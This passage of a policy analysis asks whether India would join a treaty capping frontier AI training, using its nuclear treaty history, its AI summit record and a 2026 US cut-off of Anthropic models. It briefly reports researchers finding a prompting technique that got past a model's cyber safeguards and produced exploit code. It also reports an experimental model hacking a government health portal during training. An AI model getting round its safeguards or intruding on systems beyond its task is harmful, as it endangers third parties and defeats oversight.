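| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | Yes | Little, since tests underground stayed legal | Joined |
| NPT, 1968 | No, five states keep their weapons | Its nuclear option | Refused |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | Little | Joined |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | No, easier for poorer states | New factories and costlier chemicals | Joined after others agreed to pay |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Yes | Its stock of mustard agent | Joined |
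| CTBT, 1996 | Yes | Further tests, after only one | Refused |
| Landmine treaty, 1997 | Yes | Mines along its borders | Refused |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | Yes, but exporters decide on sales | Secure access to foreign weapons | Refused |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Yes | Its whole arsenal | Refused |

India refused four treaties that applied the same rules to everyone, so equal rules are not enough to make it join. It rejected the ban on landmines because it says it needs them on its long borders with hostile neighbours, although it accepts a weaker agreement that limits how armies use them. In 2017 a group of states without nuclear weapons adopted a treaty banning those weapons, the kind of universal ban that Indian diplomats had requested for decades. India took no part in the talks, and a statement by its Permanent Mission to the UN says it will not be bound by the treaty in any way.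 None of the nuclear powers had joined the ban, so India would have been the only one to disarm.

India's refusal to join the Arms Trade Treaty is the one that most resembles its position in AI. The treaty asks states to refuse arms exports that might contribute to atrocities. India thought the text was weak on sales to terrorists. It was also the world's largest arms importer at the time, and it objected that exporters could use the treaty to break supply contracts without consequences. A state that imports its AI chips could make the same objection to an agreement that lets chip suppliers decide who has broken the rules.

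Across these nine cases, India joined the treaties that left its main defences alone and refused the rest. Equal treatment made joining easier to defend at home, money covered an economic cost, and trade restrictions on non-members gave India another reason to sign. Nine treaties are a small sample, and it is easy to find a pattern when the outcomes are already known. Still, this pattern fits the cases better than India's own explanation, which is that it refused treaties because they were discriminatory.

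### From the NPT to an AI agreement

Indian commentators have begun to compare the two technologies. Pant (2026), in *The Great AI Race*, writes that AI has moved to the centre of strategic competition much as nuclear technology did in the Cold War. To get from there to a prediction that India would refuse an AI agreement, someone would have to accept five claims:

1. India refused the NPT because it was unequal and left China armed.
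2. An AI agreement would also be unequal and leave China ahead.
3. India would value frontier AI as much as it valued the nuclear option.
4. India could develop frontier AI without help from the members.
5. India could bear whatever the members did in response.

The 1968 documents support the claim about India's motives, though they emphasize China more than inequality. The other four claims are harder to defend.

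India could object that the MIRI draft is unequal, even though its ban applies to every member, because members would keep the much larger models they already had. American and Chinese companies would go on using models trained with more than 600 times as much computation as Sarvam's largest, and India could not train one to match them. This makes the CTBT a closer parallel than the NPT. The CTBT also set one rule for everyone, but negotiators wrote it after the leading states had done most of their testing. India could repeat its complaint about being held at an unacceptably low level almost word for word in a speech on AI. It could also reuse a line from the minister's statement to the Lok Sabha (1996), the lower house of parliament, that knowledge and technology cannot be "the monopoly of a handful of countries".

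The parallel has limits. A state that has tested a bomb keeps the test data for good, but an AI model becomes outdated. If no one trained larger models, Indian developers could narrow the gap by building better products on open models, and the agreement would let them train up to the same limit as everyone else.

**Would China be bound?** China was outside the treaty in 1968, so by signing, India would have given up the option of building nuclear weapons while its rival kept building them. Under the MIRI draft, China would lead the agreement with the United States and admit inspectors to its data centres. This would benefit India, because Chinese developers are far ahead of Indian ones and a ban on larger models would slow China's progress much more than India's. An agreement among Western states alone would leave China unrestricted, as it was in 1968.

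But the same draft creates a problem that the NPT did not. Haksar thought the NPT came about because American and Soviet interests had coincided, and India was on fairly good terms with both countries. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would decide whether an Indian company could train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Any Indian government would find it hard to explain why Chinese officials should read an Indian company's code in a Chennai data centre. A neutral inspectorate like the IAEA would remove much of this objection. Trivedi's old test would also help, because India could ask whether the inspectors had the same powers in California and Beijing.

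So far there is little sign that India wants frontier AI as much as it wanted the bomb. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Indians could imagine a Chinese nuclear attack, and politicians were under pressure to respond. No event has yet created similar pressure to build frontier AI. When India hosted the international AI summit in February 2026, the agenda moved from the risks of the most advanced models to the practical use of AI (Carnegie Endowment 2026), and officials present the country more as a builder of useful applications than as a competitor at the frontier. If India does not plan to train frontier models, it would give up less by accepting limits on them.

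This could change quickly. A Chinese cyberattack that relied on advanced AI, or clear evidence that such models had given China's army an advantage, might push India toward frontier AI as China's 1964 test pushed it toward the bomb. Pride could also play a part. The 1998 paper called nuclear status "the right of one-sixth of human-kind", and that year's nuclear tests were very popular. But voters are less likely to celebrate a large training run, which few people outside the industry would notice.

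India had foreign help with the bomb. A Canadian reactor made the plutonium for the 1974 test, and American heavy water helped to run it. India could continue after the suppliers left because it had its own uranium, a plant for extracting plutonium and engineers who could copy a reactor, and because a bomb needs only a few kilograms of plutonium. India cannot copy a modern GPU this decade, and a frontier training run needs a hundred thousand or more, so the comparison with the bomb fails for a frontier model. It holds quite well for a model just above the treaty limit, because India already has many times the 320 H100s that such a run needs.

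**Could India withstand sanctions?** The sanctions of 1998 are a poor guide. They lasted months, and other countries sold India most of what the United States withheld. No second supplier has AI chips to spare, and software exports to American customers matter far more to India's economy than they did then. The long nuclear embargo after 1974 is a better comparison, and it did lasting damage. A power reactor built in 1980 still produced electricity when India received its waiver in 2008, but an AI cluster would be obsolete after 34 years without new chips. Vision IAS's *Bhabha, Cold War, nuclear technology, 1955* (2026), an exam-preparation company's summary of a newspaper column, treats India's nuclear history as a warning for AI and urges closer work with the United States. If that reading spreads among officials, the memory of the NPT could push India towards joining an AI agreement.

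Only the claim about motives is strong, and two of the others, on ability and on cost, are false for a frontier model. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that India would refuse certain kinds of agreement, but weak evidence that it would then build a frontier model. Refusing the treaty and building weapons were separate decisions too. India refused the NPT in 1968, tested one device six years later and did not declare itself a nuclear power until 1998, so refusal kept its options open for thirty years. An Indian government might well refuse an AI limit for the same reason, as a matter of strategic autonomy, without any plan to exceed it.

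India might then follow some of the rules as its own policy, as it did after its 1998 nuclear tests. It could announce that no Indian company would train above a certain size, and tighten its controls on chip exports. Other states accepted India's promise not to test again because instruments around the world would detect a test within minutes. No instrument can detect a training run of 10^24 FLOP on a few racks of GPUs in an ordinary data centre, so members of the agreement would want inspectors before they trusted an Indian promise about training.

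A compromise like the one in 2008 would not solve that. India opened 14 reactors to inspection and kept eight closed, and suppliers accepted this because India already had the bomb and the closed sites created no new threat. If India opened all but one of its data centres, 320 chips there could train a model above the limit every three months.

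## What has India said, signed and declined on AI?

India has signed most of the international statements on civilian AI since 2023, none of them binding, and it hosted the summit that produced the one with the most signatories. It has declined to sign the main statements on military AI, which are also non-binding. By the end of September 2026 it had joined neither the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models nor the AI organisation that China founded that July. Unnamed officials at the IT ministry said in September that India had no reason to pause its AI research, but they did not say whether it would sign an agreement limiting frontier training.

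### Strategic autonomy

Indian governments explain such choices by strategic autonomy, the doctrine that India should keep its freedom to decide by not binding itself to any one power or bloc. This doctrine grew out of the non-alignment policy of India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, who kept the country out of both the American and the Soviet alliances and helped found the Non-Aligned Movement in 1961. Non-alignment allowed treaties with the great powers. In August 1971, four months before its war with Pakistan, India signed a twenty-year friendship treaty with the Soviet Union that committed the two countries to consult each other if either came under threat.

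Since the Cold War, India has moved from staying out of rival groups to joining many of them at once, a policy Indian scholars often call multi-alignment. It meets the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, and China and Russia in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. It has agreements that let American warships refuel at Indian ports, and it buys air-defence missiles from Russia. None of these memberships obliges India to fight for anyone, and each gives it some leverage in the others.

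The doctrine is a better guide to the kind of agreement India will avoid than to whether India will sign one. India avoids promises of mutual defence and dislikes rules that another state can change or enforce without India's consent. It also likes to join a group but opt out of the parts it objects to. In 2022 it joined the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an American-led economic pact, but stayed out of the trade negotiations. Signing an AI agreement with exemptions would be a stronger form of the same approach. India let international inspectors into its chemical weapons sites, so the doctrine can't be taken to mean that it will refuse treaties in general.

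An Indian minister could cite strategic autonomy as a reason to refuse an AI agreement, since refusing would keep India free to train any model it liked. The minister could also cite it as a reason to sign, since the agreement would restrain the two countries whose models India might otherwise have to depend on. The doctrine is therefore more useful for predicting how India would explain its decision than what it would decide.

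Some Indian critics think this freedom is already shrinking. Bhushan argues this about Pax Silica, but trade gives the critics a stronger case. In August 2025 the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil. When the two countries reached a deal in February 2026, President Trump announced that India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil. On AI, a former Indian ambassador to China notes in The Indian Express (*In great powers' AI race, New Delhi's place will depend on capabilities*) that foreigners briefly lost access to the best American models in June 2026. He wants India to avoid depending too much on American technology and to keep Chinese models out of government systems.

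The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that India's commitment to autonomy will leave it isolated while others write the rules. India's dependence on American chips and models probably restricts it more than anything it has signed.

### The record in order

The table lists the main international texts on AI since 2023 and India's decision on each.

| Date | Text | India's decision | Does it bind? |
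|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | Did not endorse | No |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | No |
| December 2023 | UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | Voted against | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, by leaders | Not among the signatories | No |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Signed | No |
| September 2024 | Blueprint for action on military AI, Seoul | Did not endorse | No |
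| December 2024 | Second UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Abstained | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | Signed, as co-chair | No |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | Did not endorse | No |
| February 2026 | New Delhi declaration | Signed, as host | No |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding China's AI organisation | Stayed out | Yes, but nothing announced limits training |
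| September 2026 | BRICS New Delhi Declaration | Adopted, as host | No |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Had not joined by the end of the month | No |

India has never had to decide on a binding limit on AI. Its signatures show which ideas it was willing to support when doing so created no legal obligations. Its refusals are more informative, because signing those texts would not have bound it either.

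### From Bletchley to New Delhi

India signed the first of the summit texts, the Bletchley Declaration, at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, along with the European Union and 27 other countries, including the United States and China. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to identify risks together and build policies around them. But Computer Weekly reported that the text allowed national approaches to differ, so each government could decide what its promise required.

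The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced two texts, and accounts of India's position often mention only one. Singh and colleagues, for example, list India among the notable omissions, which is true of the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration (AI Seoul Summit, 2024), published on 21 May in the names of ten countries and the European Union. The ten were the G7 and three partners (Australia, Singapore and South Korea), so India's absence may reflect the guest list more than its views. The next day, India's minister joined 26 others in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (AI Seoul Summit, 2024).

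The ministers' text matters more for an agreement on training. According to Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk*, the signatories agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to develop safety tests that work across borders. This is the closest India has come to supporting the idea behind a limit on frontier models. China did not sign. The ministers did not set a threshold in FLOP, and their approach would have allowed a dangerous model with good enough safeguards, while the MIRI draft bans large training runs regardless of safeguards. The Paris summit nine months later set no thresholds.

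Even then, India was more interested in access to AI than in its dangers. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Rudra Chaudhuri, then director of the think tank Carnegie India, described a debate in Delhi over whether to open an AI safety institute like Britain's. One camp thought an Indian institute could stop rich countries from setting the world's standards alone. The other feared another layer of bureaucracy and asked whether India was considering an institute only because "the West" wanted it to. Negotiators of a 2023 declaration for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, a 29-member group that India then chaired, told Chaudhuri that getting computing power mattered at least as much as safety. In January 2025 the government announced an institute, designed as a network of universities and other bodies, that has no power to approve or stop a model.

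The Paris summit of February 2025 suited these priorities better. Prime Minister Narendra Modi co-chaired it with President Macron of France. India signed the closing statement on sustainability, human rights and inclusion, as did nearly 60 other countries, including China. The United States and Britain refused for different reasons. Britain thought the text was vague about global governance and weak on national security, while the American vice-president warned that Europe's heavy regulation could hold back innovation.

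As host of the next summit, India got to set the agenda. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), dated 19 February, deals with access to computing power, skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science and development. Ninety countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund endorsed it. (Singh and colleagues give 92 countries, probably because the official list numbers those two organisations as well.) The endorsers included the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

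Singh and colleagues counted the references to "AI safety" in each summit's declaration and found 15 at Bletchley, 14 in Seoul, 6 in Paris and none in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, including three times in the phrase "voluntary and non-binding". It refers to "secure and trusted" AI and recommends "industry-led voluntary measures". A working group had proposed a shared library of safety tests called the AI Safety Commons, and the declaration recognises what seems to be the same project under the name Trusted AI Commons.

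Singh and colleagues take the long list of signatories as a sign that India balanced very different approaches to AI. That is fair, but the declaration could attract almost everyone because it required nothing of its signatories. A limit on training would burden the United States and China most, so India's success in getting both to sign in New Delhi gives little indication of whether it could bring them into a binding agreement, or would want to.

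Thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam AI, separately promised at the summit to publish anonymised findings about how people use their models and to improve their tests in languages that AI developers have neglected. Neither promise concerns how large a model they may train. By contrast, 16 companies had made voluntary commitments on frontier safety at the earlier Seoul summit.

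### BRICS

India also chaired BRICS in 2026, and the group's leaders adopted the New Delhi Declaration on 12 September. Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026), a Press Trust of India report, quotes its main passages on AI. The leaders want poorer countries to have more access to AI resources, ask for international cooperation to keep AI safe and reliable, and support a "sovereign and self-reliant digital ecosystem". They also promised to carry out the statement on governing AI that BRICS leaders welcomed at their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro.

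The declaration contains no limit on developing frontier models. On the day the leaders adopted it, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down. Mithun MK (2026), in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, criticised the Indian government for building forums and missions around AI without ever publicly arguing that some technical progress may need to slow. The criticism is a little unfair about the timing, since diplomats negotiate such texts for months, but Modi could have raised the subject at the summit and there is no report that he did.

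India used the BRICS summit to keep its distance from Beijing. According to The Tribune's *BRICS Delhi Declaration puts AI at the heart of cooperation* (2026), the declaration congratulates India on its February summit and also acknowledges China's annual AI conference in Shanghai, so it favours neither country's project. China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed a BRICS community for open-source AI, which the group will take up at its next summit, in China.

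### Military AI and autonomous weapons

India has been much less willing to sign texts about weapons. It endorsed none of the texts from the three summits on responsible military use of AI, known as REAIM, a series that the Netherlands and South Korea started. About 60 governments endorsed the first call to action in The Hague in February 2023, and a similar number endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed. India also stayed out of a separate declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 countries support.

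On 22 December 2023, India voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The resolution, led by Austria, asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views and report back. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and Mali also voted against it. A year later, India abstained on a second resolution, which set up consultations in New York and passed by 166 votes to 3. Both resolutions were non-binding recommendations.

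India said it objected to the forum, because it wants governments to discuss autonomous weapons only under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. India has joined that treaty, whose meetings in Geneva work by consensus, so it can block any text there, but it has one vote among 193 in the General Assembly. An Indian ambassador chaired the expert group in Geneva in 2017 and 2018. India has also called a binding treaty on these weapons premature, while its rival Pakistan was the first government to call for a ban, in 2013.

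Both the objection and the votes fit India's wider treaty record, in which it stayed out of agreements that affected its main defences. They also show that India will sometimes refuse a text with no legal force that might lead to a binding one. If Indian officials come to see frontier AI as a military technology, the record on weapons is the better guide to how India would respond to a training limit. The summit record is the better guide if they go on seeing AI as a tool for farmers, schools and hospitals, which is mostly how ministers were still presenting it in 2026.

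India did not object when the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote in August 2025 to create a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments on civilian AI. The panel can publish findings but cannot make rules. It has since described the possible loss of human control over AI as a matter of collective security, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*.

### Two invitations India had not accepted

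India did not join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which China and 28 other countries founded on 16 July 2026, according to Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026). Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and open to the idea that AI should be "beneficial, safe and fair". Pakistan and Russia are founding members. Brazil and South Africa also joined, so India is the only one of the five countries that BRICS is named after that did not.

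Unlike the summit texts, the agreement creates real duties for members, but the organisation's announced work is setting standards, matching suppliers of AI with users and helping poorer countries build skills. Staying out is therefore not evidence of India's view on training limits. The Week suggests that India's likely reasons are security concerns and its ties with other powers. The former ambassador expects India to remain outside because he sees WAICO as a way to advance a "China-centric agenda", like the Belt and Road infrastructure programme, which India has also refused to join.

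Chinese leadership does not always keep India away. India was a founding member of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing and became its second-largest shareholder and largest borrower. The bank offered India loans and a large share of the votes, and it had many Western members to balance China. WAICO offers little that India lacks, and the main Western powers stayed out. If China and the United States jointly led an agreement on training, as the MIRI draft proposes, India would have less reason to treat it as a Chinese project.

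The other invitation was the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026. India was not among the first signatories, but the list published by the President of Finland remains open. By the end of the month, *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, an Indian Express article by a lawyer who studies digital rights, reported that 28 countries had endorsed the Call. The article urged India to support it, so India had evidently not done so by then.

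India was not on the first list of signatories when the Call launched, but neither were the United States, China, Britain and France, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. India's ministry may simply have been slow, or India may have wanted to see what Washington did. But South Africa and Kazakhstan signed the Call and also helped to found WAICO. A policy of joining rival groups would suggest that India do the same, but it kept its freedom by joining neither.

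The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of developing countries in New York on 22 September, the day after the launch, that AI must not create new divides. He asked those countries to make sure that their concerns "do not get deprioritised", and complained that international organisations had become "a problem for us to solve". He takes no position on the Call in the remarks that Outlook India quotes. The remarks suggest that India would judge a new institution by how many seats developing countries had in it, and would perhaps doubt that it would work at all.

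### What the IT ministry said in September 2026

On the day the Call appeared, the Press Trust of India asked unnamed sources at the IT ministry, MeitY, whether India was considering slowing down. They answered that India was "not at the frontier end of it" and so had no reason to pause its research (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026). They said India had intended from the beginning to build models and applications that work for its people, not necessarily frontier models. They added that the government was concerned about safety.

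The sources also said that the ministry was tightening its rules on reporting incidents and revising the deadlines and contents of the reports. Under rules from 2022, Indian organisations already have to report cyber incidents to the government within six hours, and the sources said that this duty covers cases in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. The Call asks for shared incident reports, so India was moving towards part of it at home without signing it.

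Four days earlier, on 17 September, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had said on the record that regulation plays a role in every new technology, that it is mainly about user safety, and that the government was working with industry to find the right approach. He compared AI with nuclear technology, which he thought was easier to make safe because it is physical. His examples and emphasis were on protecting people online. He did not propose limits on the size of models, and the report of his remarks does not say that anyone asked him about them.

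Both statements fit the government's existing policy. MeitY's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, list loss of control among the risks of AI but conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. They rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. One of their seven principles is "innovation over restraint", meaning that responsible innovation should come before caution, all else being equal. The guidelines require no licence for training and set no compute threshold.

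India had briefly tried a stricter approach in March 2024, when the ministry told companies to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. Start-ups and investors protested, and the ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. The advisory applied to releasing models rather than training them, but its reversal shows how little support there was for needing government permission, even when no Indian company was close to the frontier.

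The emphasis on applications continued in November, when the ministry was planning to subsidise inference. The IndiaAI Mission was still paying developers to train larger models, however.

### "We need not pause" and "we would not sign"

The sources were answering a question about India's own research, not about whether India would join an agreement. MeitY would not decide that alone, since the foreign ministry negotiates treaties and the Cabinet approves them. The government can ratify a treaty without a vote in parliament, though it may need a new law to enforce it. Its public reasons may also be incomplete, as they were when it refused to sign the NPT. Anonymous remarks to a news agency are weaker evidence than a minister's speech, which is weaker than a negotiating position.

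Officials reason that the calls for a pause concern frontier models, which India does not build, so India has nothing to pause. Taken at face value, this is an argument for carrying on without an agreement, but it also implies that a limit at the frontier would affect India very little. A ban only on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would not affect India's present plans. The largest planned model, BharatGen's trillion-parameter model, would probably need less than a sixteenth of that compute.

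The same reasoning becomes an objection if the limit is as low as the one in the MIRI draft. Sarvam's largest model came close to that limit, so its successor could easily be illegal. Indian officials could then say that a treaty about dangerous frontier systems was stopping work on models for Indian languages. An official who said in September that India had no need to pause could consistently sign an agreement with a higher limit and refuse this one.

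The former ambassador's view is another reason to be cautious about reading the September remarks as a refusal. He wants India to welcome any step by the United States and China that reduces risk, but to insist that rules on frontier AI be multilateral. He worries that the two countries, which have most of the world's frontier computing, will write the rules together, as the leading nuclear powers once did, and use them to control everyone else. He is retired and does not speak for the government, but Indian diplomats could still easily adopt his position, because it supports limits in principle and leaves India free to reject any particular text.

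## What would India gain and lose by staying outside, and what terms might bring it in?

Staying outside an agreement would let India train models that members could not. But India could lose access to new chips and the best American models, and its largest export industry could lose some customers. India would probably sign an agreement that restrained only the leading developers, refuse one that locked in today's ranking, and bargain hard over a limit as low as the MIRI draft's. The best argument for staying outside is that the United States withdrew two AI models from every foreigner without warning in June 2026.

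### The June 2026 cut-off

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two versions. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence programme.

Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either version to any foreign national without a licence, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export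 controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Anthropic says weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the filter also refuses more harmless requests.

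The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic was then still working with the government on access for Glasswing's foreign partners. In June, OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

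*US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) reports that India had joined Project Glasswing only weeks earlier, and that Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, had just announced a partnership with Anthropic that included 50,000 licences for its staff. Neehar Pathare, head of the security company 63SATS Cybertech, said Indian banks were designing automated security tests around the new models. Without these, he said, fixing a flaw would again take weeks instead of hours. Pankit Desai of Sequretek, another security company, thought losing Fable 5 would hardly matter but called the loss of Mythos 5 a setback. Desai's view is easier to believe, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days.

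On 25 June, with the controls still in force, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said on the sidelines of a Pax Silica summit in Washington that "we can't have abrupt cutoffs", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026). He said American officials had given India an understanding that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", but he did not mention a written guarantee. India had joined Pax Silica four months before the order, but its membership had made no difference.

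### Does the cut-off justify Indian frontier models?

Many Indian technology leaders thought so. Pratyush Kumar, the head of Sarvam AI, wrote that a country whose main technology has "external control loops" must accept that it is vulnerable (Financial Express, *Anthropic curbs revive sovereign AI debate*). Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, urged Indian organisations to try smaller models, whether Indian or open-source. Proposals for a fund of $5 billion a year also circulated (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*).

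Five billion dollars a year is more than 20 times the IndiaAI Mission's average yearly budget. It could rent enough computing for almost two training runs the size of the largest in mid-2026, if India had the chips. Paras Chopra, who founded the Indian AI laboratory Lossfunk, called a model like Fable 5 "a compute and funding game".

Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Consultancy Services chairman N. Chandrasekaran drew the opposite lesson, arguing that India can gain more from applying AI than from competing to build the largest models, according to Outlook Business' *US Blocks Foreign Access to Advanced AI Models*.

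The cut-off is a good reason for India to have a substitute ready, but the substitute does not have to be a frontier model. Most Indian users could have switched to an older American model or to a downloaded open model, which no government can withdraw. Cyber-defence is the exception, because a bank that tests its software with a weaker model than its attackers use will miss flaws that they find. No Indian model was good enough for this in June, since even Sarvam's largest was weak at practical computer work.

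The episode changed the debate more than it changed spending. Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure. But officials already wanted a larger budget for AI Mission 2.0 before the order, and they had not announced one by early December. Sarvam's $234 million came the same month, from talks that had begun earlier.

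The main effect on an agreement would be to change how Indians see a limit on training. Before June, an Indian minister could have presented such a limit as a restraint on foreign companies. Now the minister would also have to explain why India should promise not to build models as good as the ones it just lost.

### What else India could gain by staying out

If members' developers had to stop improving their models, Indian developers could keep improving theirs and would have a chance to catch up. Reliance's planned 120 MW at Jamnagar could support training runs more than 400 times the MIRI draft's limit. Catching up would still take several years and a team that India does not yet have.

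The military argument for staying out is that the MIRI draft would let the United States keep using models it already has but bar India from training equivalents. Anthropic says Mythos 5, for example, finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. If Indian generals came to think that such models decide conflicts, they would have the same reason to stay out that their predecessors had with the NPT. But India is far from building such a model, so it would go without the capability for a long time even outside the agreement.

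India would probably gain much less than it seems from investment by companies that want to escape the limits. A training run at ten times the limit would bring in only about $10 million in rent at the Mission's prices. Frontier runs would bring in billions, but they need large sites, and the Indian companies that build those sites depend on American customers.

### What India could lose

If the United States had joined the agreement, India's most direct loss would be new chips. It could lose access to models even sooner, because switching off a model takes effect the same day, while stopping a chip shipment affects what a country can do the next year. The June order affected Americans as well only because Anthropic could not tell who was foreign. Cutting off only India would be simpler, because a developer could close the accounts of companies based there.

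This matters most for IT services. India's IT and outsourcing industry earned about $315 billion in the year to March 2026, according to CNA's *'Neither feasible nor desirable'*, much of it from American and European clients. Achyuta Ghosh of the advisory firm HFS Research told CNA that these clients already expect faster and cheaper work because of AI. He said Indian providers that fall behind could lose contracts to foreign competitors, to the clients' own staff or to software. Without the best models, Indian engineers would fall behind quickly. A 1 per cent fall in the industry's revenue would be about $3 billion a year, as much as the rent from 300 of those $10 million training runs.

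Members could also refuse to buy AI products from a country outside the agreement. The European Union already regulates general-purpose models sold there, and could add a requirement that the developer had stayed within the training limit. An Indian model trained beyond that limit could then not be sold in the EU, and neither could any service an Indian IT company had built on it.

Staying out would not protect India from accidents elsewhere either. CNA reports that an experimental OpenAI model hacked an Australian government health data portal during training. Australia had no part in that training, and the same could just as easily happen to India. The only protection against such accidents is to restrain the developers who might cause them, and India would have no vote on those restraints if it stayed outside the agreement.

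India would gain less from staying outside an agreement as more countries stayed out. It would do best if it were the only country still training frontier AI, because it would be safer from foreign models and free to build its own. But other countries with some chips and engineers could reason the same way. If several of them also stayed out, the United States and China would have little reason to keep restraining themselves, and India would face faster American and Chinese progress while still far behind.

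### Indian arguments for limits

The most specific Indian proposal for a limit comes from Sundeep Waslekar, who heads the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group. In his mid-2025 essay *India's AI Gambit*, he proposes that India lead poorer countries in drafting an "AI of Humanity Agreement", which would cap training at 10^28 FLOP for ten years, with reviews every five. He argues that India has too little money, hardware and skilled labour to come near the cap, so it would give up nothing and could use the time to catch up.

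Waslekar calls this an inverse NPT, because the cap would restrain only a few leading companies, mostly American and Chinese. The agreement would also set up a shared international laboratory for science and health, modelled on the ITER fusion project, and regional training centres in India, Brazil and South Africa. He thinks Washington and Beijing might be more receptive than people expect, because neither wants to give too much control to a few corporations.

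The cap of 10^28 FLOP would still leave India room to grow. He put it at 100,000 times the compute of Indian models at the time, and it is now about 14,000 times that of Sarvam's largest model. If the compute used in Indian training runs grew fivefold a year, as it has for the world's largest runs, India would reach the cap in about six years. At the same rate, the world's largest run would reach it in the first half of 2027.

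The safety argument for a cap of 10^28 FLOP is weaker. If algorithms keep getting three times more efficient each year, a run of that size in five years would be equivalent to one using about 240 times as much compute today. A developer could build far more capable models every year without exceeding the cap. Waslekar's reviews could lower it, but by then India might be close to the cap and less keen to lower it.

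A later report by Waslekar, Futehally and Kutty (2026), with a foreword by former deputy national security adviser Pankaj Saran, puts more weight on danger to India itself. They fear that terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, which would spread quickly in a crowded country with few rural clinics. They also warned, five months before the June cut-off, that other states could restrict India's access to important AI systems in a crisis. They write that India could do nothing once AI had escaped human control, so "prevention is the only cure". They want India to support "red lines" at the United Nations and to keep models that might escape control out of its large market.

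The same report recommends that the government double the Mission's GPUs by 2028 and spend much more on AI for science, so it is not asking India to stop. This programme could fit within a high compute cap or a ban on particular dangerous abilities, but a limit of 10^24 FLOP would block much of it.

Ajay Kumar makes a different case in his Business Standard column *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026; *ahimsa* means non-violence). He sees two dangers, superintelligence and its concentration in two countries. He argues that India cannot be a bystander, because neither the United States nor China is likely to slow down alone and the rest of the world would bear the consequences without any say.

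He wants India to write rules that become stricter as a model's abilities grow, much as laboratories take more precautions with more dangerous pathogens, and he wants the IndiaAI Mission to pay for the testing these rules would need. Abroad, India would work with countries other than the two leaders on verification and shared safeguards, and press those two to accept common principles. He does not propose a cap on training, and he thinks AI's advance is "unlikely to stop". An agreement that tried to stop it would go well beyond what he asks for, though India could use the testing he proposes to check whether a treaty's members were obeying it.

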